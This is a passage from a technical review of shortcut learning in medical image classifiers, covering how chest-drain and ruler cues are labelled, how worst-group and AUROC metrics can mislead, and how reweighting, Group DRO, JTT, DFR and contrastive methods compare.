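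The detector's training probably contributed too. About 63% of its training images had a drain, and that rate influences a network's predictions when an image is ambiguous. Suppose the detector gives an image a 50% probability of a drain. In a population where 13% of patients have one, the same evidence would justify a probability of only about 8%, so a 50% cut-off is far too low for patients without pneumothorax. Intensive care patients also have feeding tubes, venous lines and monitor wires, which a detector could mistake for drains. If a fifth of the patients without pneumothorax really had a drain and the detector flagged 90% of them, it would have to wrongly flag about 35% of the others to flag 46% in total.

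Pedersen and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction when they inspected five images by eye. Three showed a small drain in an upper corner, though the detector had marked them as drain-free. With only five images, the 95% confidence interval for the share of missed drains would run from 15% to 95% even if they were a random sample. The five are unlikely to be typical. If 60% of all images marked drain-free had a drain and the detector's other labels were right, 78% of patients without pneumothorax would have a drain, a higher share than among patients with the disease. The detector probably both misses drains and reports drains that aren't there, but the published counts are not enough to estimate how often it makes either error.

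The team also found incorrect patient ages and an image in ChestX-ray14 that is uniformly grey. In PadChest, an X-ray of a skull had labels for lung diseases. A detector that always outputs "drain" or "no drain" will still assign such images to a group.

The 63% needs a separate explanation, because people made those labels and the 2020 study gave the share as 80%. To account for the whole gap, non-experts would have had to miss one in five drains, which is hard to reconcile with their almost perfect agreement with experts. The 80% could also refer only to images that really show a pneumothorax. In Oakden-Rayner's 2019 review of the dataset, 60% of the drain-free images labelled as pneumothorax seemed to show one. Removing the other 40% of these drain-free images would raise the share with drains from 63% to about 74%.

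The two figures most likely describe different selections of images. The 2020 study's AUROCs support this, because they fit a share of about 60% better than one of 80% if both groups shared the same negatives. How researchers choose images can also change the share, since patients with a drain have repeated X-rays while it is in place. A study that keeps one image per patient would probably count fewer drains, which may partly explain why Olesen and colleagues found them in less than half of the dataset's pneumothorax images.

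### What "CheXpert" stands for

Two papers that report worst-group accuracy on CheXpert may have tested different things. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) divides patients by race and sex. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines sex, age and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded sex and builds training data in which it strongly predicts the diagnosis. None of the three uses drains to define its CheXpert groups.

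| Study | What the model predicts | What defines the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | Pneumothorax | Chest drain, labelled by two students |
| Kina and Petersen | Pneumothorax | Chest drain, labelled by a detector |
| Nadir and colleagues | Pneumothorax or "No Finding" | Any device, from report text or prototypes |
| Ye and colleagues | "No Finding" | Race and sex |
| Li and colleagues | Fluid around the lungs | Sex, age and view |
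| Achara and colleagues | Fluid around the lungs | Sex |

The third row uses CheXpert's "Support Devices" label, which covers any device, including pacemakers and breathing tubes, rather than only chest drains. By this label, 92% of the pneumothorax images in the data that Nadir and colleagues selected have a device, whereas Olesen and colleagues found that only about half of the dataset's pneumothorax patients had a chest drain. A group without devices is therefore much smaller than a group without drains, and it leaves out untreated patients who have a pacemaker or a venous line.

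The comparison images also differ. "No Finding" means that the report mentions no disease, and only 3.5% of these images have a device. The selection leaves out patients with other diseases, including those who have a drain because of fluid around the lungs. A classifier that relies on drains would raise false alarms on those with drains.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

If nobody has labelled a cue, a program can still divide the images into groups, and people can then work out what the images in each group have in common. The 2020 study used k-means clustering to do this for pneumothorax. In 2025, Bissoto and colleagues sorted images of skin lesions and chest X-rays with a newer method, DOMINO, which fits overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the image features and the classifier's predictions. They left the true diagnoses out of its input so that a hospital could run it on new patients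 before their diagnoses are known.

The first test used CheXpert images with two artificial cues, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each cue appeared, independently of the other, in a share *p* of the images with an enlarged heart and a share 1 − *p* of the others, with *p* between 0.6 and 0.8. The lines were treated as a known cue and the tag as a hidden one. Dividing the test images by the lines alone missed the much larger differences in accuracy that the tag caused. DOMINO's clusters revealed those differences without labels for either cue.

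On unaltered CheXpert images, the method found clusters in which the classifier was right less than 60% of the time, compared with around 90% in most clusters. But the clusters did not match recorded attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity. They show which images the classifier fails on but not why, so someone would still have to look at the images to label them for chest drains.

A cluster with low accuracy may not share a visible feature, because DOMINO also uses the classifier's predictions to form clusters. A setting controls how much those predictions count, and it was 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin images. A high setting tends to group the images that the classifier classifies as malignant. If malignant lesions are rare, nearly all of these are false alarms. That could explain much of the skin lesion cluster with 5% accuracy, where almost all the lesions were benign.

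Li and colleagues combine inferred groups with a small set of real labels. They use networks to predict attributes from the image, and use the labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. In the example above, this correction would give an image marked as drain-free a 28% chance of really having no drain. The method gives less weight to uncertain labels. For an attribute with two values, a 50% probability has a weight of 0 and a 95% probability has a weight of 0.71. This should reduce the swamping of small groups if the labelled set contains enough rare cases to correct their probabilities.

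Achara and colleagues start from a known attribute, such as sex, and look for the image regions where it affects the classifier. They compare heat maps from three networks: the classifier under test, one trained to predict the attribute, and one trained on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated. Regions that the first two networks share, after accounting for the third, may contain the cue. They then sort the images by where these regions lie. For sex in CheXpert, the regions lay mostly around the shadow of the breast or below the lungs.

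The team used half of the test images to learn which patterns went with errors. In the other half, the riskiest fifth of the images contained well over a fifth of that half's errors. Annotators can save time by looking at the riskiest images first, but they still have to recognise the cue themselves.

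## How reliance on a cue is measured

Once the test images have group labels, researchers must choose a score, and their choice can make the same classifier look slightly flawed or useless. One example is the drain rule from the introduction, which scores an image 1 if it shows a chest drain and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose drains appear in 80% of the images with a pneumothorax (the positives) and in 2% of the images without one (the negatives).

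In symbols, worst-group accuracy is

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}\,[\hat{y}_i = y_i] .$$

Here *ŷ* is the classifier's yes-or-no answer, so somebody must first choose a cut-off. The drain rule's worst-group accuracy is still 0.

### Seven AUROCs for one rule

The AUROC needs no cut-off, but it does need a set of positives *P* and a set of negatives *N*. If *s* is the classifier's score for a randomly drawn image, then

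$$\text{AUROC}(P, N) = \Pr(s_P > s_N) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_P = s_N) .$$

Papers on spurious cues fill in *P* and *N* in at least seven ways.

| Score | Positives | Negatives | What it measures | Drain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | All | All | Ranking in this particular mixture of patients | 0.89 |
| Positives with a drain | Drain | All | Whether treated patients stand out from everyone without the disease | 0.99 |
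| Positives without a drain | No drain | All | Whether untreated patients stand out from everyone without the disease | 0.49 |
| Within the drain group | Drain | Drain | Detection of the disease when everyone has a drain | 0.5 |
| Within the no-drain group | No drain | No drain | Detection of the disease when nobody has a drain | 0.5 |
| Aligned | Drain | No drain | Ranking when the drain points to the right answer | 1.0 |
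| Misaligned | No drain | Drain | Ranking when the drain points to the wrong answer | 0.0 |

The overall score is an average of the last four, weighted by how many pairs of images each one covers. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of positives with a drain and *q* the share of negatives with one, it becomes

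$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = p(1-q)\,A_{\text{aligned}} + (1-p)\,q\,A_{\text{misaligned}} + pq\,A_{\text{drain}} + (1-p)(1-q)\,A_{\text{no drain}} .$$

For the drain rule this is 0.784 · 1 + 0.004 · 0 + 0.016 · 0.5 + 0.196 · 0.5 = 0.89. The rule fails on every pair in which the positive has no drain and the negative has one, but only one pair in 250 is of this kind, so these failures barely lower the score. The failure is also hard to see in the score of 0.49 for positives without a drain, because neither patient has a drain in 98% of those comparisons and the formula counts each tie as half a success.

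The drain rule's AUROC of 0.49 for patients without a drain is close to chance, but in a clinic the rule would find none of those with the disease. Because the AUROC can hide this failure, *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) also reports sensitivity at 95% specificity. The drain rule's only useful cut-off has a specificity of 98%, and its sensitivity there is 100% for patients with a drain and 0% for patients without one.

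*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defined the within-group score and the two cross-group scores for software that detects abusive comments. A word such as "gay" can be a spurious cue there, like the drain, because abusive comments mention it often and a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as abuse. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposed the difference between the two cross-group scores as a separate measure. In tests on predictions of reoffending, income and cardiac arrest, this measure showed disparities that a comparison of within-group scores did not. The drain rule is an extreme case, with a difference of 0 between its within-group scores and 1 between its cross-group scores.

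The within-group scores are still the best measure of how well a classifier reads lungs, although, as with MedCLIP, they can't measure how much it relies on the drain. Recalibrating each group separately, as Kina and Petersen do, can greatly change the aligned and misaligned AUROC without changing the within-group scores.

In these terms, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' test "with drains" gives an aligned AUROC, and their test "without drains" gives a within-group one. Neither test could show whether drains cause false alarms. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared each subgroup of positives with the negative class and reported the lower of the two scores as "worst group AUC". They chose this measure for ChestX-ray14 because so few of the images show a pneumothorax. Despite the similar names, the drain rule would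 get 0.49 on worst group AUC but 0 on worst-group accuracy.

In the drain studies, any score that pools the negatives also depends on how many of them have a drain. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a related problem with a score that mixes one subgroup into a general sample. In its examples, the score changes with the proportion of positives and negatives in the test set even though the bias stays the same.

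None of these AUROCs would detect a small score increase for drains that never lifts a negative above a positive. Borkan and colleagues therefore also compare positives with positives. If the cue has no effect and the two groups of patients are otherwise alike, a positive with a drain should outscore one without it half the time, whereas under the drain rule it always does. Real patients with and without drains are seldom otherwise alike, though, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax.

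### One number from two

Kina and Petersen report both aligned and misaligned AUROC. Their DenseNet-121, after ordinary training on CheXpert images, scored 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on misaligned ones, not far from the drain rule's 1 and 0. The test set has 25 images in each group, so the choice of test images alone gives the misaligned score a standard error of roughly 0.07, which is small compared with the gap between the two scores.

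To choose settings for their training methods, they needed a single number, and they took the harmonic mean of the two scores. It belongs to a family called power means:

$$M_k = \left(\frac{A_{\text{aligned}}^{\,k} + A_{\text{misaligned}}^{\,k}}{2}\right)^{1/k} .$$

With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary average, which would give the DenseNet 0.61. As *k* goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lower of the two scores, 0.226. The harmonic mean (*k* = −1) gives 0.37. It penalizes a method that improves on one kind of case by getting worse on the other, but unlike the minimum, it still uses all the images.

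### Calibration by group

A classifier is calibrated by group if its probabilities match the facts among patients with the cue and, separately, among patients without it:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid G = g,\, R = r) = r .$$

*R* is the predicted probability of disease, and *G* is whether the drain is present. Of the images in group *g* that the classifier gives a 30% probability, 30% should show the disease.

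A model can be calibrated both for patients with a chest drain and for those without one, yet rely entirely on the drain to predict pneumothorax. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, 80 among the 98 with a drain and 20 among the 902 without one. A rule that assigns an 82% probability of disease when it detects a drain and 2% otherwise is calibrated in both groups, although it uses no information about the lungs.

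The failure appears when the proportion of patients with a pneumothorax in each drain group changes. In a test set where that proportion is half in both groups, a rule that uses only the drain should predict a 50% risk for everyone. Instead, the rule overestimates the risk by 32 percentage points for patients with a drain and underestimates it by 48 for those without one. Kina and Petersen found a less extreme version of this pattern in a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a pretrained image encoder that they kept frozen. On a balanced test set, the classifier was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for those without. Calibration by group is therefore evidence about reliance on a cue only if the cue and the disease are uncorrelated in the test set.

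It also helps to know whether the classifier is badly calibrated for reasons other than the cue. Pedersen and colleagues drew separate calibration curves for patients with and without drains and found MedCLIP overconfident overall, though slightly less so for patients with drains. Most of this overconfidence is probably unrelated to drains. For patients without pneumothorax, predictions were on average less than 0.25 away from 0.5, so their average predicted probability must have been above 25%, while only 10.4% of images in the test set are positive.

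### A zero that isn't about rulers

A worst-group accuracy of 0 may not prove that a classifier relies on the cue when one class is rare. In the ISIC 2020 skin lesion test set that Nadir and colleagues used, 115 of the 6,345 images are melanomas.

| | Ruler | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 27 | 88 |
| Benign | 625 | 5,605 |

Calling every lesion benign gives an accuracy of 98.2% here overall and 0% in the worst group. Nadir and colleagues' baseline, a simple classifier on top of BiomedCLIP's output, has exactly these figures. They attribute the 0% accuracy to a strong bias towards the majority groups. That is a fair description, but the majority consists of benign lesions, with or without rulers.

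The baseline's AUROC of 0.863 shows that it had learned something about melanoma. The problem was its 50% cut-off. There are 54 benign lesions for every melanoma, so the evidence in an image must raise the odds of melanoma more than 54-fold before a calibrated probability passes 50%, and few images of moles are that clear. A classifier that ignored rulers could therefore easily get the same score of zero.

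The table below gives results, as percentages, for four of the classifiers in the comparison. Just Train Twice trains a classifier a second time, with extra weight on the images it got wrong the first time. SpurCon is Nadir and colleagues' own method.

| Classifier | Worst group | All test images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0 | 98.2 | 86.3 |
| Baseline with small groups weighted up | 58.6 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
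| Just Train Twice | 51.0 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| SpurCon | 65.0 | 80.3 | 84.8 |

A different method does best in each column. Giving the small groups more weight seems to fix the baseline, but it also gives melanomas so much more weight that it has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off, and the AUROC fell slightly. A fairer comparison would lower the original baseline's cut-off until it flagged as many lesions as the weighted version, then compare the results for each group again.

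The two worst-group figures for the baseline measure different kinds of mistake. The 0% is the sensitivity for a group of melanomas, while the 58.6% is the specificity for benign lesions with a ruler. A cut-off that misses fewer cancers but produces more false alarms can move the minimum from the melanomas to the benign lesions without any change in how the classifier treats rulers.

Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, the share of flagged images that really belong to the class. The published accuracies and group sizes imply that the weighted version flagged at least 1,500 benign lesions, so at most 7% of the lesions it flagged were melanomas. Across their benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. They consider this alarming for medical diagnosis, although a dermatologist might accept many false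 alarms to avoid missing a melanoma.

Small groups make the measured accuracy imprecise. The test set has 27 melanomas beside a ruler, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and at an accuracy of 60% the standard error is 9 points. The spread that Nadir and colleagues report (3.8 points for SpurCon) comes from repeating the training with five random seeds, so it doesn't include the variation from which lesions ended up in the test set. Reporting the lowest group accuracy also biases the result downward. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in both melanoma groups, the lower measured accuracy would average about 76.5%.

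### Reweighting the test set

Researchers can change the mix of groups in a test set without collecting new images by weighting some images more than others. If a group makes up a share *u* of the images and should count for a share *t* of the total, each of its images gets the weight *t*/*u*. The result depends heavily on the choice of *t*.

The drain rule scores 0.89 with the original mixture. It would score 0.5 if drains were equally common with and without pneumothorax, and 0.11 if the two shares were swapped. A classifier that ignores drains and reads lungs moderately well might have an AUROC of 0.80 in every kind of pair. By the formula above, the drain rule's overall score is (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, so it beats this classifier only when drains are more than 60 percentage points more common among positives than among negatives.

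Rankings of real classifiers change in the same way. On Waterbirds, Nadir and colleagues' baseline and Just Train Twice have almost the same accuracy on the test images as they come, 89.0% and 89.1%. Reweighted to the training mixture, in which nearly all waterbirds are on water, the baseline wins by 97.4% to 89.7%. In the worst group it loses by 58.1% to 84.5%. (The two also use different networks, so the training method isn't the only difference between them.)

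Two scores with similar names can give very different results. Nadir and colleagues' "adjusted average accuracy" reweights the groups to their shares in the training data, where the cue helps predict the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues' "adjusted accuracy" is the accuracy on a dataset with equal groups, where the cue is uninformative. If a tenth of the training patients had a pneumothorax, the drain rule would get 98% × 0.9 + 80% × 0.1, or about 96%, on the first score and 50% on the second.

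Weighting the groups equally magnifies the noise in the small ones. In the ISIC test set, each melanoma with a ruler would count as much as 208 benign lesions without a ruler.

Researchers also use a score before the final test, to decide which version of a model to keep. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost when the validation images used for this choice have no group labels. On average over six datasets, choosing by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 percentage points compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by overall AUROC lowered it by 8.4 points, and choosing by accuracy in the worse of the two classes lowered it by only 1.8. The last result is encouraging for hospitals without labelled cues, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. The drain rule is right on 80% of positives and 98% of negatives, so it scores 80% by this criterion,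 and researchers would have no reason to reject it.

### Changing the cue in the picture

All the scores so far compare different patients, so a gap can appear even when a classifier doesn't rely on the cue. Suppose a classifier ignores drains and detects every large pneumothorax but no smaller ones. If 90% of the pneumothoraces with drains are large, but only 40% of those without, it will detect 90% of the drained cases and 40% of the rest.

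Comparing cases of similar size removes part of this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) looked only at small pneumothoraces. With simple classifiers on frozen encoders, most models did well on images with a drain, but none did better than guessing on images without one. When the models had to outline the pneumothorax instead, they did badly with or without a drain. This is fairly good evidence that the high classification scores didn't come from detecting the air around the lung, though the drained patients may still have differed in other ways.

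Looking inside the network gives a different kind of evidence. Izmailov and colleagues train a separate linear classifier to predict the cue from the network's features. This shows whether the features contain information about the cue, but not whether the network uses it for the diagnosis. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, come closer to measuring use. They divide each image into blocks, rank the blocks by their importance to the classifier, and combine the rankings over the whole test set. The classifier may be relying on the patient's sex if its ranking resembles that of a network trained to recognise sex more closely than would be expected from a classifier trained on balanced data. They describe this evidence as correlational, and two networks can use the same part of the chest for different reasons.

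Editing the image tests the cause directly. The researcher keeps the patient, adds or removes the cue, and measures the change in the classifier's score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s\big(x_i^{\text{with cue}}\big) - s\big(x_i^{\text{without cue}}\big)\Big] .$$

The drain rule has a Δ of 1, and the classifier that detects only large pneumothoraces has a Δ of 0, although comparing patients with and without drains would have suggested that both relied on the drain. The ink experiment by Winkler and colleagues and the swapped side markers in the COVID-19 study also tested reliance by changing the cue. Ink and letters are easy to paste into an image, but removing a drain is harder because something plausible has to fill the space where it was.

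Recent work does this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) add or remove a cue, such as a pacemaker in a heart patient's X-ray, and confine the change to a small area with a mask that the method generates automatically. They tested the method on two large chest X-ray datasets, a skin lesion dataset and photographs of faces.

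*RadEdit* (2023) makes the opposite edit, removing the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and keeping the drain. This turns a common aligned image into a rare misaligned one, in which a classifier that relies on drains should still predict pneumothorax. The method needs masks for both the pneumothorax and the drain. In the same test, an older editing method, LANCE, kept most of the drain but turned the pneumothorax into something like a wire, so a classifier's response to that image would show very little about its reliance on drains.

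A diffusion model tends to make an unfamiliar image look more like its training images, so even a convincing edit to the drain may also change the X-ray's contrast or texture. In *RoentMod* (2025), a strength setting from 0 to 1 controls how far the edited image may depart from the original, and board-certified radiologists, rather than another model, checked the results. But radiologists can't see every trace that a network can detect. A useful control is to edit a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, and see whether the score changes as much.

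When a program removes the drain from an X-ray, the change in score shows how much the classifier relied on the drain in that image. But the edited image can still differ from an X-ray of an untreated patient, because two days after treatment the lung has often partly expanded again. Researchers therefore still need X-rays of patients who haven't been treated yet to find out how many new pneumothoraces the classifier would miss in an emergency department.

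## Training methods that protect the worst group

The drain rule misclassifies only the 40 misaligned cases among the introduction's 1,000 imaginary X-rays, so ordinary training does little to discourage it. Group-robust methods give those 40 mistakes more influence, some by weighting the images differently and others by changing the features that the final classifier receives.

### Weighting the groups

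The simplest method weights each image inversely to the size of its group, so that all four groups count equally:

$$L_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} L_g .$$

In the imaginary data, an X-ray showing an untreated pneumothorax then counts 44 times as much as one with neither drain nor disease. The drain rule is right on only half of the weighted total, no better than chance. In practice, programs often get the same effect by drawing images from every group equally often.

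Reweighting by group needs a group label for every training image. Weighting the two diagnoses equally needs no labels for the cue, but a rule that predicts the diagnosis from the drain alone would still be right on 89% of the weighted total.

Equal weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few images. A standard formula gives an effective sample size of 16 / Σ(1/*n*<sub>g</sub>), so the 1,000 X-rays carry about as much information as 141 equally weighted ones. The classifier also learns from a mixture in which half the patients have a pneumothorax, so it will overestimate the probability of pneumothorax at most hospitals.

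Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, sets the weights by how badly the network is doing in each group. It looks for the network parameters θ that make the largest group error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big[L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big].$$

The second term gives small groups extra priority, because a low training error on 20 images is weak evidence of low error on new patients. With *C* = 1, it adds 0.22 for a group of 20 images and 0.03 for a group of 880.

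Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight *q*<sub>g</sub> for every group and raises it faster where the error is larger. Leaving out the size term, the update is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}} ,$$

after which the network takes a step to reduce the weighted sum of the group errors. Suppose the four weights start at 0.25, and the error is 0.1 in the aligned groups and 2.0 in the misaligned ones. With η = 0.01, and if the errors didn't change, each misaligned group would have a weight of 0.43 after 100 steps and each aligned group 0.07.

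Both methods have trouble with large networks. Delzer and Bender explain that such a network can memorise the few misaligned training images while still relying on the cue for new ones. The training error is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the errors has almost no effect. The usual remedies are strong weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, and stopping training early.

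Izmailov and colleagues tested how early stopping affects group reweighting and Group DRO, using a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%. Neither method improved on this when training ran to the end, with reweighting reaching 67.7% and Group DRO 68.5%. Stopping when worst-group validation accuracy was highest raised these figures to 77.4% and 90.7%.

Incorrect diagnostic labels cause a different problem for Group DRO. If many images in a group are mislabelled, the group's error stays high unless the network memorises them, so the algorithm keeps raising the group's weight. In ChestX-ray14, the group with the least reliable labels seems to be pneumothorax without a drain, which is the group the method is supposed to protect.

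### Learning from a first network's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels on the training images. It trains a first network for a short time and collects the set *E* of training images that this network gets wrong. It then trains a second network with those images weighted up by a factor λ:

$$L_{\text{JTT}} = \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i ,$$

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the error on image *i*. If the first network had learned the drain rule exactly, *E* would contain the 40 misaligned X-rays. With λ = 24, they would count as much as the other 960 together.

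JTT assumes that the first network's mistakes, the set *E*, are mostly misaligned cases, which is doubtful for medical images. *E* will also include images with wrong labels. If the disease is rare, the first network may classify nearly every image as healthy, and *E* will then consist mainly of diseased images, with or without the cue. On the ISIC 2020 skin images, JTT could therefore give extra weight to melanomas in general, three quarters of which have no ruler beside them.

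Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) also starts with an ordinary network, but keeps most of it. Its premise is that the network has learned to detect the disease as well as the cue, and that only its last layer gives the cue too much weight. The researcher removes that layer and runs a set of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group, through the rest of the network. This turns each image into a list of numbers *z*. A new linear classifier with weights *w* then learns the diagnosis *y* (coded as 1 or −1) from the *m* balanced images:

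$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The last term drives many of the weights to zero. Izmailov and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Only the held-out images need group labels, but the size of the smallest group limits how many of them each fit can use. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 133 validation images, so each balanced subset has 532.

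If DFR's premise is right, methods that retrain the whole network should add little beyond what DFR achieves. Results on Waterbirds support this. DFR raised the ordinary network from 68.9% to 91.1%, and the best version of Group DRO reached 90.7% without DFR and 89.9% with it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO works mainly by improving the last layer.

### Making the features ignore the cue

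Contrastive methods train the features themselves. They pull the feature lists of some pairs of images together and push others apart. *SpurCon*, from Nadir and colleagues, starts with a frozen encoder and trains a small network on top of it. For an image *i* and another image *p* with the same diagnosis, it increases

$$\ell_{i,p} = \log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a \ne i}\exp(\cos(z_i, z_a)/\tau)} ,$$

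which is large when *i* is closer to *p* than to the other images in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate.

SpurCon sorts the images that share *i*'s diagnosis into three sets. *P*<sub>1</sub> contains images of the same patient with the cue changed, *P*<sub>2</sub> images of the same patient with the cue unchanged, and *P*<sub>3</sub> images of other patients. The total error is

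$$L = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p \in P_k(i)} \ell_{i,p}, \qquad (\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3) = (4,2,1).$$

The ideal pair for *P*<sub>1</sub> is two X-rays of one collapsed lung, taken just before and just after a doctor inserted the drain. If the small network maps both to nearly the same features, a classifier that uses those features can't rely on the drain. An ordinary linear classifier then makes the diagnosis. On medical images, this classifier also weights the groups by size, so SpurCon is an addition to reweighting.

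Disentanglement methods divide the features into a part *z*<sub>1</sub> for the disease and a part *z*<sub>2</sub> for the cue. Müller and Berens train a network to predict the disease from the first and the cue from the second, with a penalty *D* for any statistical dependence between the two:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{disease}}(z_1) + L_{\text{cue}}(z_2)\big) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2).$$

They try three versions of *D*. Distance correlation compares which pairs of images lie far apart in *z*<sub>1</sub> with which lie far apart in *z*<sub>2</sub>, and it is zero only if the two parts are independent. Mutual information has the same property, but a second network has to estimate it during training. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the distributions of *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> differ. This seems to be the wrong quantity, because if *z*<sub>2</sub> were an exact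 copy of *z*<sub>1</sub>, the penalty would be practically zero even though the parts would be completely dependent.

An adversarial version keeps the features in one piece. A second classifier tries to predict the cue from them, and the encoder learns to make it fail:

$$L = L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{cue}} .$$

Each method needs different labels.

| Method | Cue or group labels for training images | Other use of group labels |
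|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by group | All | Deciding when to stop |
| Group DRO | All | Choosing *C*, weight decay and when to stop |
| JTT | None | Choosing λ and the length of the first round |
| DFR | None | A balanced held-out set for the last layer |
| SpurCon | All, but predicted labels will do | Deciding when to stop |
| Disentanglement | All | None strictly needed |

### How far reweighting goes by itself

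Nadir and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison on medical cues in August 2026. The cue in CheXpert is any medical device, not only a drain, and the cue in ISIC 2020 is a ruler. They predicted the cue labels for the training images from a few examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage. Contrastive Adapters is an older method related to SpurCon.

| Method | Network for medical images | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
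|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | BiomedCLIP, frozen | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Reweighting by group | BiomedCLIP, frozen | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| JTT | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| DFR | ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
| Contrastive Adapters | CLIP | 77.7 | 50.8 | 24.6 |
| SpurCon | BiomedCLIP, frozen | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

SpurCon came first on all three datasets, but reweighting accounts for most of its advantage over ordinary training. On CheXpert, reweighting gained 35.4 points and the contrastive step added 2.0. The AUROC hardly moved, from 0.888 to 0.889. The contrastive step added more on ISIC, 6.4 points. (The starting score of zero there comes mostly from the cut-off, so it exaggerates what reweighting achieved.)

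Reweighting probably does better here than with the full ResNet-50 on Waterbirds because the encoder is frozen, and a linear classifier with 512 inputs cannot easily memorise about 34,000 images.

Reweighting and SpurCon had the advantage of an encoder pretrained on biomedical images. JTT and DFR used a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, and Contrastive Adapters used CLIP, also a general-purpose model. Differences in the results could therefore come from the training method, the network, or both. Nadir and colleagues also give no score for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much JTT and DFR improved it.

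The baseline on CheXpert is also suspiciously weak. In the training mixture, predicting pneumothorax whenever a device is present would be right 97% of the time, and devices are easy to detect from BiomedCLIP's features. Yet when the team reweighted the test results to match that mixture, ordinary training scored only 75.9%, against 84.4% for the reweighted classifier. Ordinary training should do well on the training mixture, and it did beat the reweighted classifier on the training mixtures of Waterbirds and ISIC. Either the CheXpert baseline was poorly fitted or the test images differ from the training images in some way besides the mixture, so part of the 35-point gain may have nothing to do with devices.

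It is also unclear whether SpurCon's central idea matters on medical images. On an artificial dataset of shapes with holes, giving extra weight to pairs that differ only in the cue raised worst-group accuracy from about 60% to 80.7%. But on the ISIC validation images, increasing α<sub>1</sub> from 4 to 50,000 changed the result only from 67.5% to 67.7%. Nadir and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of weights, but it may also be that few pairs differ only in the cue. For the medical datasets, the team balanced the groups in each batch instead of keeping a patient's images together, and in ISIC, two images of one patient usually show different moles.

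Müller and Berens's benchmark from February 2026 gives a cleaner comparison because every method trained the same ResNet-18. The models had to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays. The spurious cue was the patient's sex, which matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table shows the AUROC on a test set where this link was reversed. Rebalancing means sampling the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often.

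| Method | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Rebalancing raised the network's score from worse than guessing to 0.84, and the best disentanglement methods reached 0.85. That difference is too small to separate them, given standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 across the five training runs. The rebalanced network performed best after two passes through the data, so it had little opportunity to memorise the rare cases.

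Distance correlation and adversarial training may have done poorly without rebalancing because sex and disease match in 95% of the images, so any feature that predicts the disease also predicts sex. A penalty on information about sex then also penalizes the network for detecting fluid. Rebalancing removes this conflict, and the score for distance correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.85. Mutual information somehow avoided the problem, but it took 52 minutes to train, compared with two for rebalancing.

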